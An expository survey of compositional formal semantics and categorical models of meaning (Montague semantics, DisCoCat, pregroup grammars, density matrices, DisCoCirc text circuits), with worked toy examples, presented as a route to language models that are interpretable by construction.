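# Compositional formal semantics as a route to interpretable language models

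## Compositional meaning, word vectors and what it means to interpret a model

Compositional formal semantics, a branch of logic and linguistics, treats the meaning of a sentence as something that can be calculated from its words and grammar. Since 2010, a group of researchers that began at Oxford and Cambridge has tried to build language models on this basis. Such a model learns word meanings from data but uses grammar to determine how to combine them, so people can know how it will combine them before training starts. Ordinary language models, including those behind today's chatbots, also learn how to combine words from text, so anyone who wants to know how they do it has to find out after training.

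The grammar-based models draw on two older traditions. One knows how to combine meanings and the other knows how to learn them.

### From sentences to formulas

The principle of compositionality holds that the meanings of an expression's parts and the way they combine determine the meaning of the whole. The same words can therefore have different meanings when they combine differently. For example, "big dogs and cats" has two meanings, because "big" can attach to "dogs" alone or to "dogs and cats" (*Compositionality*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004).

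The usual argument for the principle is that people understand sentences they have never seen before. Kartsaklis (2014), in *Compositional Operators in Distributional Semantics*, quotes a letter in which the logician Gottlob Frege gave what is still the most widely accepted explanation, that we can construct the sense of a new sentence because its parts correspond to words we already know. Philosophers disagree about how far natural languages follow the principle.

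The logician Richard Montague (1930–1971) turned it into a calculation. He saw "no important theoretical difference" between English and the artificial languages of logic, and he required that every rule of grammar have a partner that works on meanings. If F is a grammar rule that builds an expression out of parts e₁ to eₖ, and m assigns meanings to expressions, then there must be an operation G such that

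m(F(e₁, …, eₖ)) = G(m(e₁), …, m(eₖ)).

Building a sentence and then taking its meaning gives the same result as taking the meanings of its parts and then combining them. Mathematicians call a map with this property a homomorphism.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Montague Semantics* (2011) gives a simple example in which "walk" means the set of walkers and "sing" means the set of singers. The grammar rule that forms "walks and sings" is paired with the operation of taking the overlap of the two sets, so "John walks and sings" is true if John is in the overlap. Since everyone in the overlap is also a walker, the sentence entails "John walks" without anyone having to add that inference by hand.

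"Every man walks" needs more machinery, because "every man" does not name anyone. Kartsaklis works it through in lambda notation, in which λz.walks(z) is the function that takes an individual z and returns true if z walks. The dictionary has three entries:

- man: λy.man(y)
- walks: λz.walks(z)
- every: λP.λQ.∀x[P(x) → Q(x)]

The entry for "every" takes two properties, P and Q, and returns true if everything that has P also has Q. Grammar joins "every" and "man" into a noun phrase, and the partner operation feeds the noun's meaning to the determiner's, which puts "man" in the place of P:

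every man: λQ.∀x[man(x) → Q(x)]

Grammar then joins the noun phrase to the verb, and "walks" takes the place of Q:

every man walks: ∀x[man(x) → walks(x)]

In compositional formal semantics, "Every man walks" is translated as "for every x, if x is a man, then x walks." Each line of the derivation follows from the one before by an explicit rule, so a reader who doubts the result can check every step.

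The formula treats "man" and "walks" as bare symbols, so it doesn't show that walking is closer in meaning to strolling than to banking. The semanticist Barbara Partee joked about this limitation, saying that in the field's notation the meaning of life is LIFE′. Kartsaklis judges the purely logical approach inefficient for any real application, and cites a 2006 system that missed most of the cases when it had to decide whether one text followed from another.

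### Words as counts

Distributional semantics starts from the words instead, representing each one as a vector, a list of numbers learned from the contexts in which the word occurs. The idea goes back to linguists of the 1950s, including Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth, who noticed that words with similar meanings, such as "oculist" and "eye-doctor", occur in similar contexts.

In its simplest form the method is counting. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, give counts from Wikipedia of how often certain words appear near certain others. Four of their columns are enough to show the pattern:

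| | computer | data | pie | sugar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 2 | 8 | 442 | 25 |
| strawberry | 0 | 0 | 60 | 19 |
| digital | 1670 | 1683 | 5 | 4 |
| information | 3325 | 3982 | 5 | 13 |

Each row is a word vector. Researchers usually compare two word vectors by taking the cosine of the angle between them. They multiply the rows entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both vectors. With counts like these, the cosine is 1 when two words occur with the same context words in the same proportions, and 0 when they share no context words. On these four columns, "cherry" and "strawberry" have a cosine of about 0.97, although one is far more frequent than the other, while "cherry" and "digital" have a cosine of about 0.02. Real count vectors have tens of thousands of columns, most of them zero, and newer methods learn shorter vectors with few zeros, but the principle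 is the same.

This gives a graded notion of similarity, which Montague's formulas lack, and it comes directly from text without a lexicographer. The notion is rough, though. Coecke, Sadrzadeh and Clark (2010), in *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Distributional Model of Meaning*, report that the nouns one such system placed nearest to "introduction" include "launch", "advent" and "arrival", but also "absence", which appears in much the same contexts and means nearly the opposite.

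### The word-order problem

There is not enough text to make vectors for sentences as we do for words, by counting the contexts they appear in. *Linguistic Matrix Theory* (2017) gives this as the reason the method stops at words. Kartsaklis makes the stronger point that no corpus of any size would be enough, since speakers can always produce sentences that are not in it. Sentence vectors therefore have to be built from word vectors, and counting contexts gives no rule for combining them.

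The common stopgap is to add or average. Coecke and colleagues use a toy space in which "dog" has the vector (6, 5, 7), for the number of times it occurs near "eat", "sleep" and "run". Suppose, with invented numbers, that "cat" is (5, 8, 3) and "chase" is (1, 0, 9), and ignore plurals. Then:

dogs chase cats = (6, 5, 7) + (1, 0, 9) + (5, 8, 3) = (12, 13, 19)

cats chase dogs = (5, 8, 3) + (1, 0, 9) + (6, 5, 7) = (12, 13, 19)

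The sums are equal because addition ignores order, so they would be equal for any numbers. Multiplying entry by entry also ignores order, and gives (30, 0, 189) for both sentences. *Vector-based Models of Semantic Composition* (Mitchell and Lapata, 2008) repeats an older example of two sentences that use exactly the same words and so have the same average, even though in one an office worker has a drinking problem and in the other a drunken office manager hits a sales worker with a bottle.

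Weighting the vectors helps only to a limited extent. Suppose we multiply the subject's vector by α and the object's by β. "Dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" now have different vectors, but the difference between them is (α − β)(dog − cat), which does not depend on the verb. Replacing "chase" with "feed" in both sentences gives the same difference. Weighting therefore records which animal comes first in the sentence but cannot record who does what to whom.

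These crude methods still did well in tests. Mitchell and Lapata asked 49 people to rate the similarity of pairs such as "the fire glowed" and "the fire burned", and found that multiplying word vectors entry by entry matched the ratings better than adding them. But every item in their test had one noun and one verb, so ignoring word order could not hurt their results. Six years later, Kartsaklis still called such mixtures hard to beat on many tasks, which probably has as much to do with the tasks as with the method.

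A more principled repair is to combine vectors with the tensor product, which keeps all the information by tabulating every product of an entry of one vector with an entry of the other. Using it to pair each noun with a vector for its grammatical role preserves who did what. But the results are very large. Kartsaklis calculates that with 300 numbers per vector, the sentence "dog bites man" takes up more than 19 terabytes. Sentences of different shapes also yield arrays of different sizes, so "dogs sleep" cannot be compared with "dogs chase cats".

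### Learning the rule or writing it down

Most of the field responded by letting a neural network learn how to combine words. In the recursive networks of the early 2010s, which Kartsaklis describes, the vector for a phrase is

y = g(W[w₁; w₂] + b),

where [w₁; w₂] is the two word vectors laid end to end, W is a matrix of learned numbers, b a learned vector and g a simple curved function. Order now matters, because a word in the left slot meets different columns of W from a word in the right slot. But with 300 numbers per word, W has 180,000 entries. Training chose all of them, for no other reason than that they reduced the network's errors, and no designer can point to one and say what it stands for.

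A neural language model takes this much further. In a newer draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given "So long and thanks for", their example model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, including 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". To write text, the system picks a word according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats. A neural language model computes the probabilities through many layers of arithmetic that depend on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and the largest models have many trillions.

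A language model's many parameters are hard to interpret because none of them has an agreed meaning. A telephone directory is also long, but anyone can read it because each entry does. Whatever the network has learned about subjects, objects and verbs is somewhere in the parameters, in a form that nobody specified. De Felice (2022), in *Categorical Tools for Natural Language Processing*, called the mechanism of GPT-3, a well-known model of the time, a "black box". Researchers have ways of looking inside, but they have to start from the trained parameters.

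The alternative is to write down the rule for combining words and learn only the word meanings. This requires a notation for how things combine, and these researchers chose one from category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies composition in general. The basic notion here is a process, which is anything that turns inputs of certain types into outputs of certain types. In a string diagram, boxes represent processes and wires represent whatever passes between them.

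In a diagram of "dogs chase cats", two wires labelled "noun" enter a box marked "chase" from above, and one wire labelled "sentence" leaves it below. A small triangle marked "dogs" sits at the top of the left-hand wire, and another marked "cats" sits at the top of the right-hand wire. No wire enters a triangle, because the process starts with a word's meaning. Swapping the two triangles produces a different diagram, because the left-hand wire represents the chaser.

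One may redraw a diagram by stretching a wire or sliding a box along it, but may not change which output feeds which input. Coecke and colleagues rely on a theorem that an equation between processes follows from the axioms of the algebra if and only if it follows from the rules for diagrams, so a correct redrawing is a proof.

To calculate with the picture, one fills its boxes with tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of indices. A vector has one index and a matrix has two. *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Distributional Model of Meaning*, Griffith and Master's guest post on the 2010 paper of the same name, gives an example with three people named Maria, John and Cynthia. The verb "likes" is a table with a row and a column for each person. An entry is 1 if the person in the row likes the person in the column, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the table by a vector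 that picks out the subject and another that picks out the object returns a single entry. That entry is 1 for "John likes Maria" and 0 for "Maria likes John", which solves the word-order problem. If the result is to be a vector and not just true or false, the verb needs a third index for the vector's components.

The step from diagrams to arithmetic is a functor, a mapping from one system of composable processes to another that preserves how they are composed. If F is a functor, then applying F to "f followed by g" gives F(f) followed by F(g). Here the functor sends each wire to a vector space, each box to a tensor, and the connection between two boxes to the operation of multiplying their entries and summing over the index they share. This is Montague's condition with diagrams in place of expressions and arrays in place of logical formulas. DisCoCat, the model of Coecke and colleagues, is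 based on this idea. De Felice shows that the same diagrams can be mapped to logic, tensors, neural networks or quantum circuits.

### What counts as interpreting a model

A model is interpretable by construction if its design assigns meanings to its internal parts before anyone analyses the trained model. The table for "likes" is interpretable in this way, and would stay readable with a million people in it. The other route, post-hoc interpretability, uses analysis after training to explain a model that nobody designed to be explained.

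An explanation also has to be true of the model. Its faithfulness is the degree to which it matches what the model computes. Suppose a network labels the review "the film was not good" as negative, and an analyst concludes that it applied "not" to "good". A person would read the sentence that way, but the network may only have learned that short reviews containing "not" tend to be negative, in which case it will mislabel "not bad". The analyst's explanation is plausible either way, and only further tests can show whether it is faithful.

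A string diagram avoids this doubt about how the words combine, because the diagram that explains the combination is also the instruction for carrying it out. The doubt still applies to the contents of the boxes. Griffith and Master filled in their table by hand. If a computer had learned it from text, the design would still guarantee that "John likes Maria" uses John's row and Maria's column, but not that the number there has anything to do with liking.

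The guarantee is real but partial. People who want to understand language models disagree about whether knowing a model's structure in advance gives assurances that later analysis cannot, and about how much this approach limits the language the model can handle and the work it can do.

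## How a sentence's meaning is computed from its grammar

In DisCoCat, a grammar assigns a type to each word, the types cancel in a particular pattern, and the model applies the same pattern to the words' tensors. Coecke and colleagues published the procedure in 2010 with small examples that they filled in by hand, and left running it on real text for later.

### Types that cancel

The model uses a pregroup grammar, a kind of grammar that the mathematician Joachim Lambek introduced in 1999. It starts from a few basic types, of which two are enough here: n for a noun and s for a complete statement. Every type also has a right adjoint, marked with a small r, and a left adjoint, marked with a small l. They cancel the type from opposite sides:

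n nʳ → 1  and  nˡ n → 1

The 1 is the empty type, which disappears next to any other type. An adjoint resembles a reciprocal in arithmetic, where 5 × 1/5 = 1, except that order matters, so nʳ n does not cancel.

| Word class | Example | Type |
|---|---|---|
| noun | dogs | n |
| intransitive verb | sleep | nʳ s |
| transitive verb | chase | nʳ s nˡ |
| adjective | big | n nˡ |

A transitive verb therefore yields a statement once it has a noun on its left and another on its right, and an adjective yields a noun once it has a noun on its right. "Dogs chase cats" reduces like this:

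n (nʳ s nˡ) n → s nˡ n → s

A string of words is a sentence if its types reduce to s. "Dogs chase" reduces only to s nˡ, because the verb still lacks an object, and "dogs cats chase" reduces only to n s nˡ. "Big dogs chase cats" has the types n nˡ n nʳ s nˡ n. The nˡ of "big" cancels the n of "dogs", which leaves the types of "dogs chase cats", and these reduce to s as before.

A reduction can be drawn as a string diagram, in which a U-shaped wire joins each pair of types that cancel and another wire runs from the remaining s to the bottom of the page. The diagram shows which noun fills which place in the verb.

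The idea of reading these wires as arithmetic came from physics. In *The Mathematics of Text Structure*, Coecke (2019) recalls that when he gave a talk around 2004 on diagrams for quantum teleportation, Lambek remarked, "Those are pre-groups!" Vector spaces have an operation that behaves exactly like the U-shaped wire, so a diagram of a sentence's grammar can also serve as instructions for a calculation. Other grammars with suitable wires would work, and later versions of DisCoCat use several of them.

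### From types to tensors

The functor F that carries grammar to vectors needs only two choices, a space N for nouns and a space S for sentences. The rest follows:

- F(n) = N and F(s) = S
- F(x y) = F(x) ⊗ F(y), so types side by side become tensor products of spaces
- F(nʳ) = F(nˡ) = N, because vector spaces do not distinguish left from right

A noun is therefore a vector in N. An adjective has type n nˡ, so it is a matrix in N ⊗ N that maps one noun vector to another. An intransitive verb is a matrix in N ⊗ S, and a transitive verb is a tensor with three indices in N ⊗ S ⊗ N.

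Each cancellation becomes a sum over the index that two tensors share, an operation known as contraction. If α is the reduction that takes the types of the words w₁ … wₘ to s, then

meaning of w₁ … wₘ = F(α)(w₁ ⊗ … ⊗ wₘ).

For a transitive sentence this comes to

sentenceⱼ = Σᵢₖ subjectᵢ · verbᵢⱼₖ · objectₖ,

where i runs over the entries of the subject, k over those of the object and j over those of the sentence.

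Suppose that N has two dimensions, with dogs = (1, 0) and cats = (0, 1), and that S has only one, so that a sentence's meaning is a single number. The index j then has one value and can be dropped, which leaves "chase" as a table with a row for each chaser and a column for each animal chased:

| chase | dogs | cats |
|---|---|---|
| dogs | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| cats | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The calculation for "dogs chase cats" has four terms, one for each cell:

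(1 × 0.1 × 0) + (1 × 0.9 × 1) + (0 × 0.2 × 0) + (0 × 0.1 × 1) = 0.9

Swapping the two nouns selects the opposite corner of the table, so "cats chase dogs" gives 0.2. Adding word vectors would give the same result for both word orders. Every sentence's meaning is in S, whatever its grammatical structure, so one can compare "dogs sleep" with "dogs chase cats", which the plain tensor product did not allow.

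A statement can also be represented by two numbers, one for true and one for false. If "dogs chase cats" is (0.9, 0.1), then "dogs do not chase cats" should be (0.1, 0.9). Coecke and colleagues get this result by making "not" a matrix that swaps the two numbers. They build "does" from wires alone, so it passes information along unchanged. In one of their examples, "likes" is three parts "loves" and one part "hates". The similarity between "John likes Mary" and "John does not like Mary" is then 3/8, or 0.6 after dividing by the lengths of the vectors, as their own definition requires. They concede that a similarity above zero may seem unintuitive, but it follows from including some of "hates" in "likes". The swap only makes sense for two numbers, and they list a "not" for larger sentence spaces among the unsolved problems, along with "and", "or" and "if".

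The 2010 paper paired each vector space with a grammatical type and ran the two calculations side by side. The version with a functor came soon afterwards, but Anne Preller later proved that a functor of this kind out of a pregroup must be trivial, according to *categorical compositional distributional semantics*, an entry in the online mathematics reference nLab. A pregroup also has the reverse rule 1 → nʳ n, so n expands to n nʳ n and cancels back to n, and the two count as the same type in the pregroup. If N has d dimensions, then N ⊗ N ⊗ N has d³, and the only positive whole number with d = d³ is 1, so noun vectors would have a single entry. The solution is to let the functor act on the diagrams, whose wires record how the types cancelled and not just that they did. This also suits ambiguous sentences, since one string of words can have two diagrams and so two meanings.

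### Learning the tensors from text

Noun vectors can come from counts of neighbouring words, as in ordinary distributional semantics. A verb needs something else, because its tensor has to act on nouns. Sadrzadeh, Clark and Coecke (2014), in *The Frobenius anatomy of word meanings I*, use a method that Edward Grefenstette and Sadrzadeh had proposed in 2011. One finds every use of the verb in a large body of text, takes the tensor product of its subject's vector and its object's vector, and adds up the results:

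verb = Σ subject ⊗ object

With the two-entry vectors above, each use of "chase" adds 1 to one cell. If the text contains "dogs chase cats" nine times, "cats chase dogs" twice, and "dogs chase dogs" and "cats chase cats" once each, the sum is [[1, 9], [2, 1]]. Dividing by 10 gives the table in the example.

The 0.9 therefore measures how typical the sentence is of the text and is not directly connected to whether it is true. Even "dogs never chase cats" would add to the same cell unless someone excluded it.

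Real noun vectors overlap, which helps the method handle word combinations that don't occur in its data. Suppose "wolves" never occurs with "chase", but its other contexts give it the vector (0.8, 0.2). Then the value of "wolves chase cats" is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, because the model treats wolves largely as dogs.

Marco Baroni and Roberto Zamparelli used a different method for adjectives in 2010. Phrases such as "red car" and "red dress" are common enough to have count vectors of their own. The method can therefore search for a matrix for "red" whose products with the vectors for "car" and "dress" come closest to the observed vectors for the phrases. *Quantization, Frobenius and Bi Algebras from the Categorical Framework of Quantum Mechanics* (2017), a review of the field, reports that a team including Grefenstette and Sadrzadeh extended this method to verbs in 2013. But the method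 had difficulty with relative pronouns, quantifiers and prepositions because there was too little data.

A summed table is easier to check than a fitted matrix, because a reader can trace each cell back to the sentences that contributed to it. Entries in a fitted matrix can't be traced this way, because each one depends on all the training phrases at once. Some researchers have also built verb tables from noun vectors that a neural network learned. These tables are even harder to interpret, because nobody has assigned a meaning to their rows and columns.

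The summing method also gives a transitive verb only two indices, for subject and object, when it should have a third for the sentence. In the first implementations, sentences of different grammatical types ended up in different spaces, which removed one of the model's main advantages.

### Copying, merging and discarding

The repair uses a Frobenius algebra, which here means a small set of operations on vectors whose axes are fixed. Three of them matter for language:

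- copy turns (a, b) into the matrix [[a, 0], [0, b]]
- merge turns the matrix [[a, b], [c, d]] into (a, d)
- discard turns (a, b) into the number a + b

When merge acts on two separate vectors, it multiplies them entry by entry, so (a, b) and (c, d) give (ac, bd). If the entries are all 0 or 1, the result has a 1 only where both vectors do, which is how the word "and" behaves.

To give a verb its missing index, one uses N itself as the sentence space and copies either the subject index or the object index. With the subject copied, a sentence means

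subject ⊙ (verb × object),

where ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. In the example, chase × cats is (0.9, 0.1), and multiplying by dogs gives (0.9, 0). All sentences now live in N, at the price of treating a statement as a modified noun.

Relative pronouns make better use of these operations. "Who" occurs near so many different nouns and verbs that counting its neighbours says almost nothing about its meaning. Sadrzadeh and colleagues don't count at all and build the word entirely out of wiring. As a subject pronoun it has the type nʳ n sˡ n, so "animals who chase cats" reduces to a noun:

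n (nʳ n sˡ n) (nʳ s nˡ) n → n

The wires inside "who" multiply the noun's vector, element by element, by the vector "chase cats" gives for its subject, and then discard the sentence output. With animals = (1, 1), the result is (1, 1) ⊙ (0.9, 0.1) = (0.9, 0.1), which is mostly dogs. "Whom" has the type nʳ n nˡˡ sˡ and does the same for objects. *The Frobenius anatomy of word meanings II* (2014), by the same authors, adds "whose". "Who" and "whom" contain no learned numbers, so anyone can work out their whole contribution before training.

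A phrase's computed meaning can still be wrong. In one example from Sadrzadeh and colleagues, Mary loves one man to degree 1/4 and another to degree 1/2, Jane loves a third to degree 1/5, and nobody loves a fourth. Their model correctly gives the first two men, with their degrees, for "men whom Mary loves". For "men whom women love", it gives all three men whom Mary or Jane loves. But their set-based definition of that phrase requires every woman to love the man, which is true of none of the four. With a plural noun, the model's sums produce the reading "some women", while the definition means "every woman". The two readings agree for "Mary" because she is one person.

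There is also a clash with the repair for verbs. *Compositional Distributional Semantics with Compact Closed Categories and Frobenius Algebras* (2015) points out that if sentences copy the subject index, "men like football" and "men who like football" receive the same vector. The grammar gives the first, a statement, type s and the second, which names a group of people, type n, but using N as the sentence space erases this difference.

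### Ambiguity and entailment

Any single vector has trouble representing a word with unrelated senses. Counting contexts for "bank" gives an average of money and rivers, as though the word had one meaning that was a bit of each. *Open System Categorical Quantum Semantics in Natural Language Processing* (Piedeleu, Kartsaklis and colleagues, 2015) replaces the vectors with density matrices, which physicists use when they are uncertain which state a system is in.

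A word with one sense v becomes the matrix v ⊗ v. A word with several senses becomes a weighted sum of such matrices, with weights that add up to 1. If money = (1, 0) and river = (0, 1), an even mixture of the two senses is

½ [[1, 0], [0, 0]] + ½ [[0, 0], [0, 1]] = [[½, 0], [0, ½]].

The averaged vector, scaled to length 1, would give [[½, ½], [½, ½]]. The off-diagonal entries distinguish one blended meaning from two separate ones. This difference is quantified by von Neumann entropy, which is 1 bit for the mixture and 0 for the blend.

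Piedeleu and colleagues use mixtures only for words whose unrelated senses happen to share a spelling. Related senses, such as a bank as an institution and as a building, share one vector. To find the senses, they group the contexts in which a word occurs and compute a vector for each group. They expect "river bank" to be less ambiguous than "bank". In the toy example, if "river" keeps only the river axis, one sense is left and the entropy falls to 0.

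Using density matrices doesn't require a new grammar, because they support the same U-shaped wires as vectors, so the functor can send the same diagrams to them. At first, the only evidence from data was a small experiment that the researchers called preliminary. *Quantum Methods for Managing Ambiguity in Natural Language Processing* (2025) lists later work, including a 2020 procedure by Francois Meyer and Martha Lewis for learning density matrices from text.

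Density matrices can also represent the fact that every dog is an animal. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't show that "dog" entails "animal" but not the reverse. *Distributional Sentence Entailment Using Density Matrices* (2015) orders density matrices so that a narrower word comes below a broader one, and adds a score for the strength of the relation. If one ignores relations that score below a threshold, however, A could entail B and B could entail C without A entailing C.

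*Graded Entailment for Compositional Distributional Semantics* (2016) proposes a measure that fits better with the rest of the model. A word with matrix A entails a word with matrix B to degree k, where k is the largest number between 0 and 1 for which B − kA is positive, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues. For a matrix with zeros off the diagonal, this just means that there are no negative entries. Let dog = [[1, 0], [0, 0]], and let animal = [[½, 0], [0, ½]], an even mixture of dogs and cats. Then

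animal − k dog = [[½ − k, 0], [0, ½]],

which is positive up to k = ½. In the other direction, dog − k animal has −k/2 in the bottom corner, so k has to be 0. "Dog" entails "animal" to degree ½, and "animal" does not entail "dog" at all.

The degree is only ½, even though every dog is an animal, because of how the matrices are scaled. Coecke notes that if the entries on the diagonal always add up to 1, no word can fully entail a different one. If we instead scale each matrix so that its largest eigenvalue is 1, animal becomes [[1, 0], [0, 1]] and the degree is 1.

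If two sentences have the same structure, the first entails the second to a degree at least as high as the product of the degrees to which its words entail the corresponding words in the second. For example, if "dogs" entails "animals" to degree 0.5 and "chase" entails "pursue" to degree 0.8, then "dogs chase cats" entails "animals pursue cats" to a degree of at least 0.4. This only holds for positive sentences. "No dogs bark" does not entail "no animals bark", although the second entails the first.

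The measure is also fragile. *Conversational Negation using Worldly Context in Compositional Distributional Semantics* (2021) notes that k is 0 whenever A has a component that B lacks. If "dog" appears even once in a context where "animal" never does, k may drop to 0, which is a serious drawback for matrices learned from text.

The toy matrices for "bank" and "animal" are identical, although "bank" is ambiguous and "animal" is general. A single density matrix therefore cannot distinguish ambiguity from generality. Piedeleu and colleagues suggest applying the construction twice, so that one layer records ambiguity and the other records entailment. The result no longer corresponds to anything in quantum physics, but word meanings in this form can still be combined according to the grammar.

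### Quantifiers, negation and "very"

Standard DisCoCat is linear, so doubling the numbers in a word's tensor doubles the numbers in the result. Toumi and de Felice (2023), in *Higher-Order DisCoCat*, show that some words cannot work this way, and their simplest example is "very".

Suppose that a "very big car" is a "big big car", so that "very" takes the matrix f for "big" and applies it twice. A tensor acts linearly, so doubling f would have to double the result. But applying 2f twice gives four times the result of applying f twice, so no tensor can represent "very" in this sense, no matter how much text it is learned from.

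Negation has the same problem. The swap matrix works for "John does not like Mary" because John is one person. Suppose "dogs" is the sum of the vectors for five dogs, three of which are asleep. "Dogs sleep" is then (3, 2), with three counts for true and two for false. Swapping gives (2, 3), which counts the dogs that are awake, but "no dogs sleep" is false because three are asleep. Getting the right answer requires determining whether any dog sleeps before applying the negation, and that first step is not linear.

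This limits what the standard model can express even if every entry is 0 or 1. The model then covers the part of logic that uses "and" and "some", but it lacks the general "not" needed to build "every" out of "some". Montague's system relies on functions that take other functions as inputs, like the entry for "every" in lambda notation. Tables of zeros and ones do not supply such functions, so De Felice corrects the 2010 paper's presentation of this version as a Montague-style semantics.

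Toumi and de Felice bring those functions back by treating a word's meaning as a function that takes diagrams as inputs and returns a diagram. The function for "very", for example, takes the diagram for "big" and returns two copies of it in a row. This is allowed because the function copies the diagram itself, before the diagram is turned into a calculation with numbers. They compare this to quantum computing, where no circuit can copy an arbitrary quantum state but anyone can copy the instructions for a circuit.

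They borrow a device for negation from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who drew logical statements as diagrams more than a century ago. Boxes stand for properties, wires stand for individuals that exist, and a circle around part of a diagram negates that part. To represent "no", they join the diagrams for its noun and verb and draw a circle around both. For "every", they draw one circle around the verb and another around the whole diagram, so "every dog sleeps" becomes "there is no dog that does not sleep".

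Toumi and de Felice wrote a program that sets up a random world of 42 individuals and evaluates sentences in this way, including "every big man sleeps" and "no man is an island". It checks the answers against a direct search through the individuals. The check uses tables of true and false. They name experiments as the natural next step. It is not yet clear what the circle should do with a learned value such as 0.9.

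Another way to handle quantifiers keeps everything linear. Jules Hedges and Sadrzadeh, whose work the 2017 review describes, give the noun space an axis for each set of individuals, instead of one for each individual as in the earlier examples. "Most cats" can then be a combination of all the sets that contain most of the cats, and an operation that intersects sets replaces merging. The drawback is that this requires many more axes, since a world of 20 individuals has more than a million sets.

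*A Diagrammatic Calculus for a Functional Model of Natural Language Semantics* (Boyer, 2025) uses diagrams without vectors. It treats words as typed functions, as in the programming language Haskell, and adds what programmers call effects, which record that a calculation might fail or have several possible outcomes. In "the cat sleeps", the effect allows for there being no cat, and in "a chair", it leaves open which chair is meant. Wires in the diagrams stand for these effects, and rules for redrawing the diagrams remove them until only a truth value is left. Boyer aims to show when two ways of analysing a sentence amount to the same calculation. Someone has to choose the function for each word, so the approach is closer to Montague's than to a model that learns word meanings from text.

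### The arbitrary sentence space and the isolated sentence

DisCoCat specifies how to map word meanings into the sentence space but leaves the choice of that space open. Coecke lists this among the model's flaws, and nLab describes the choice as "not well understood". In the examples so far, the meaning of "dogs chase cats" has been represented as 0.9, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, 0), and copying the object index would give (0, 0.9).

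The choice of which index the verb copies affects how similar two sentences appear. Take "dogs chase cats" and "dogs chase dogs", with the same table for "chase". If the verb copies its subject index, the sentences are (0.9, 0) and (0.1, 0), which point in the same direction, so their cosine is 1 and they count as perfectly similar. If it copies its object index, they are (0, 0.9) and (0.1, 0), so their cosine is 0 and they count as completely unrelated. The grammar doesn't determine which is right, because both calculations follow the same reduction to s.

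Coecke's other main complaint is that DisCoCat only computes meaning up to the level of the sentence. Each sentence becomes a finished vector, and the obvious way to combine several vectors is to merge them as if the sentences were joined by "and". Merging ignores order, so the word-order problem recurs at the level of sentences. This is harmless for a list of unconnected facts, but not for Coecke's example of a mayonnaise recipe, where adding the oil before the egg yolk would spoil the result.

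Sentences in a text also change what later ones mean. Coecke gives the example "Alice is a dog. Bob is a person. Alice bites Bob." The third sentence reports a dog biting a person only because of the first two. In DisCoCat, the first two can't affect the third, because "Alice" has the same vector throughout and the third sentence doesn't take the earlier ones as input. Coecke solved this by making each sentence a process that acts on the people and things it mentions, which turns a whole text into a circuit.

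## Text circuits and their quantum versions

In DisCoCirc, which Coecke proposed in 2019, every person or thing in a text has its own wire. The wire starts with the noun's learned meaning and runs down the page, and each statement about that noun becomes a box on the wire. In a story where Alice is a dog and bites Bob, the "is a dog" box sits above the "bites" box on Alice's wire, so the wire already carries the information that Alice is a dog when it reaches "bites".

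Wang-Maścianica, Liu and Coecke (2023) point out in *Distilling Text into Circuits* that this also removes DisCoCat's arbitrary choice of a sentence space, because the space of a sentence's meaning now consists of the wires of its nouns.

### Drawing a text

The text circuit for "Alice walks north. Bob walks south. Carol follows Bob" is a diagram with three triangles at the top, which stand for Alice, Bob and Carol. A wire runs down from each triangle. Alice's wire passes through a box for "walks north", and Bob's passes through a box for "walks south". Lower down, a wider box for "follows" sits across Bob's and Carol's wires. All three wires leave the bottom of the diagram. *Scalable and interpretable quantum natural language processing* (Duneau, Bruhn and colleagues, 2024) uses stories of this kind and treats a phrase such as "walks north" as one box.

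Earlier sentences go higher in the circuit. Boxes on different wires can slide past each other, so putting "Bob walks south" before "Alice walks north" gives the same circuit. "Walks south" and "follows" can't change places, because both act on Bob's wire. If Carol followed Bob before he set off, she would take whatever direction he had at the time. The circuit keeps the order of two events only where one could affect the other.

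If the text continued with "Bob turns around," the box for that sentence would act only on Bob's wire. Carol would keep going south, because the circuit represents following as a single event. Anyone who thinks Carol should turn with Bob has to draw a different circuit, which makes the disagreement visible to both sides.

Each wire in the drawing can carry two numbers, one for north and one for south. "Walks north" outputs (1, 0), "walks south" outputs (0, 1), and "follows" copies the leader's direction to the follower. The tensor product of the three wires has eight entries, one for each combination of directions. At the end of the text, the entry for "Alice north, Bob south, Carol south" is 1 and the other seven are 0.

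This design gives up one advantage of DisCoCat, which put all sentences in the same space. Here "dogs sleep" has one wire and "dogs chase cats" has two. *Quantum Algorithms for Compositional Text Processing* (Laakkonen, Meichanetzidis and Coecke, 2024) compares such texts by giving each one the nouns it lacks, so "dogs sleep" gets an extra wire for cats, with no boxes on it.

### Boxes with holes

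In "Alice runs quickly", the adverb describes the running rather than Alice. DisCoCirc therefore draws "quickly" as a frame, which is a box with a hole in it, and puts "runs" in the hole. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) uses frames for adverbs, conjunctions, and verbs that take a whole clause, such as "sees" in "Alice sees Bob dance". Frames can also be nested, as in "very quickly".

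A frame takes a process as its input, like the functions that Toumi and de Felice introduced for "very". But *Efficient Generation of Parameterised Quantum Circuits from Large Texts* (2025) notes that frames have no direct translation into quantum circuits. Laakkonen and colleagues replace each frame with ordinary boxes above and below its contents, so "runs quickly" becomes a first "quickly" box, then "runs", then a second "quickly" box. This construction is linear in the frame's contents. It can change "big", but it can't apply "big" twice, which is what "very" did in Toumi and de Felice's proposal.

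The replacement can also damage the grammar. When a frame has more wires inside than outside, the procedure deletes a wire. In one example from Laakkonen and colleagues, this leaves "hates" with too few wires for a transitive verb. They accept such boxes and give them learned circuits as usual. A trained model may therefore contain a version of "hates" that corresponds to nothing in English, and a design that assigns each box a meaning in advance would have none for it.

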